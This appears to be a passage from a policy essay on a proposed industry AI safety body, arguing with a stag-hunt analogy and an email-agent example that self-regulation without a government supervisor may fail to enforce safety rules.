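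Google, OpenAI and Anthropic call their planned safety body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would support outside testing before release and accredit auditors, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of a report by The Information. Meta and many developers of open-source models are expected to fall outside the first round of assessments, unless their models become capable enough to qualify. The body could therefore start without many of the developers whose releases are hardest to reverse.

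The three companies modelled the AI body on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin argues that self-regulation works there only because the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it, and that the AI body would have no such supervisor. The heads of the leading AI companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September, but it is only "morally binding". Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. That is strong support for the general idea, though it doesn't show which standards people would accept.

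A shared body could still make it easier for each company to accept a panel's conditions. Landemore and Tang compare the race between AI companies to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag to a hare, and would leave only if they feared that someone else would leave first. If AI companies are in this position, each company mainly needs a trustworthy way to see that the others are keeping to the agreement.

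This may fairly describe a catastrophe that would harm every company, but it fits the email agent less well. Suppose all the companies agree that their agents must ask before each purchase, and one secretly drops the rule. Its agent becomes more convenient, so the company wins customers, while other people bear most of the losses from the extra mistakes. The company would gain by breaking the agreement even if it trusted everyone else to keep it. An industry body could expose it, but only a regulator or a court could force it to restore the approval step.
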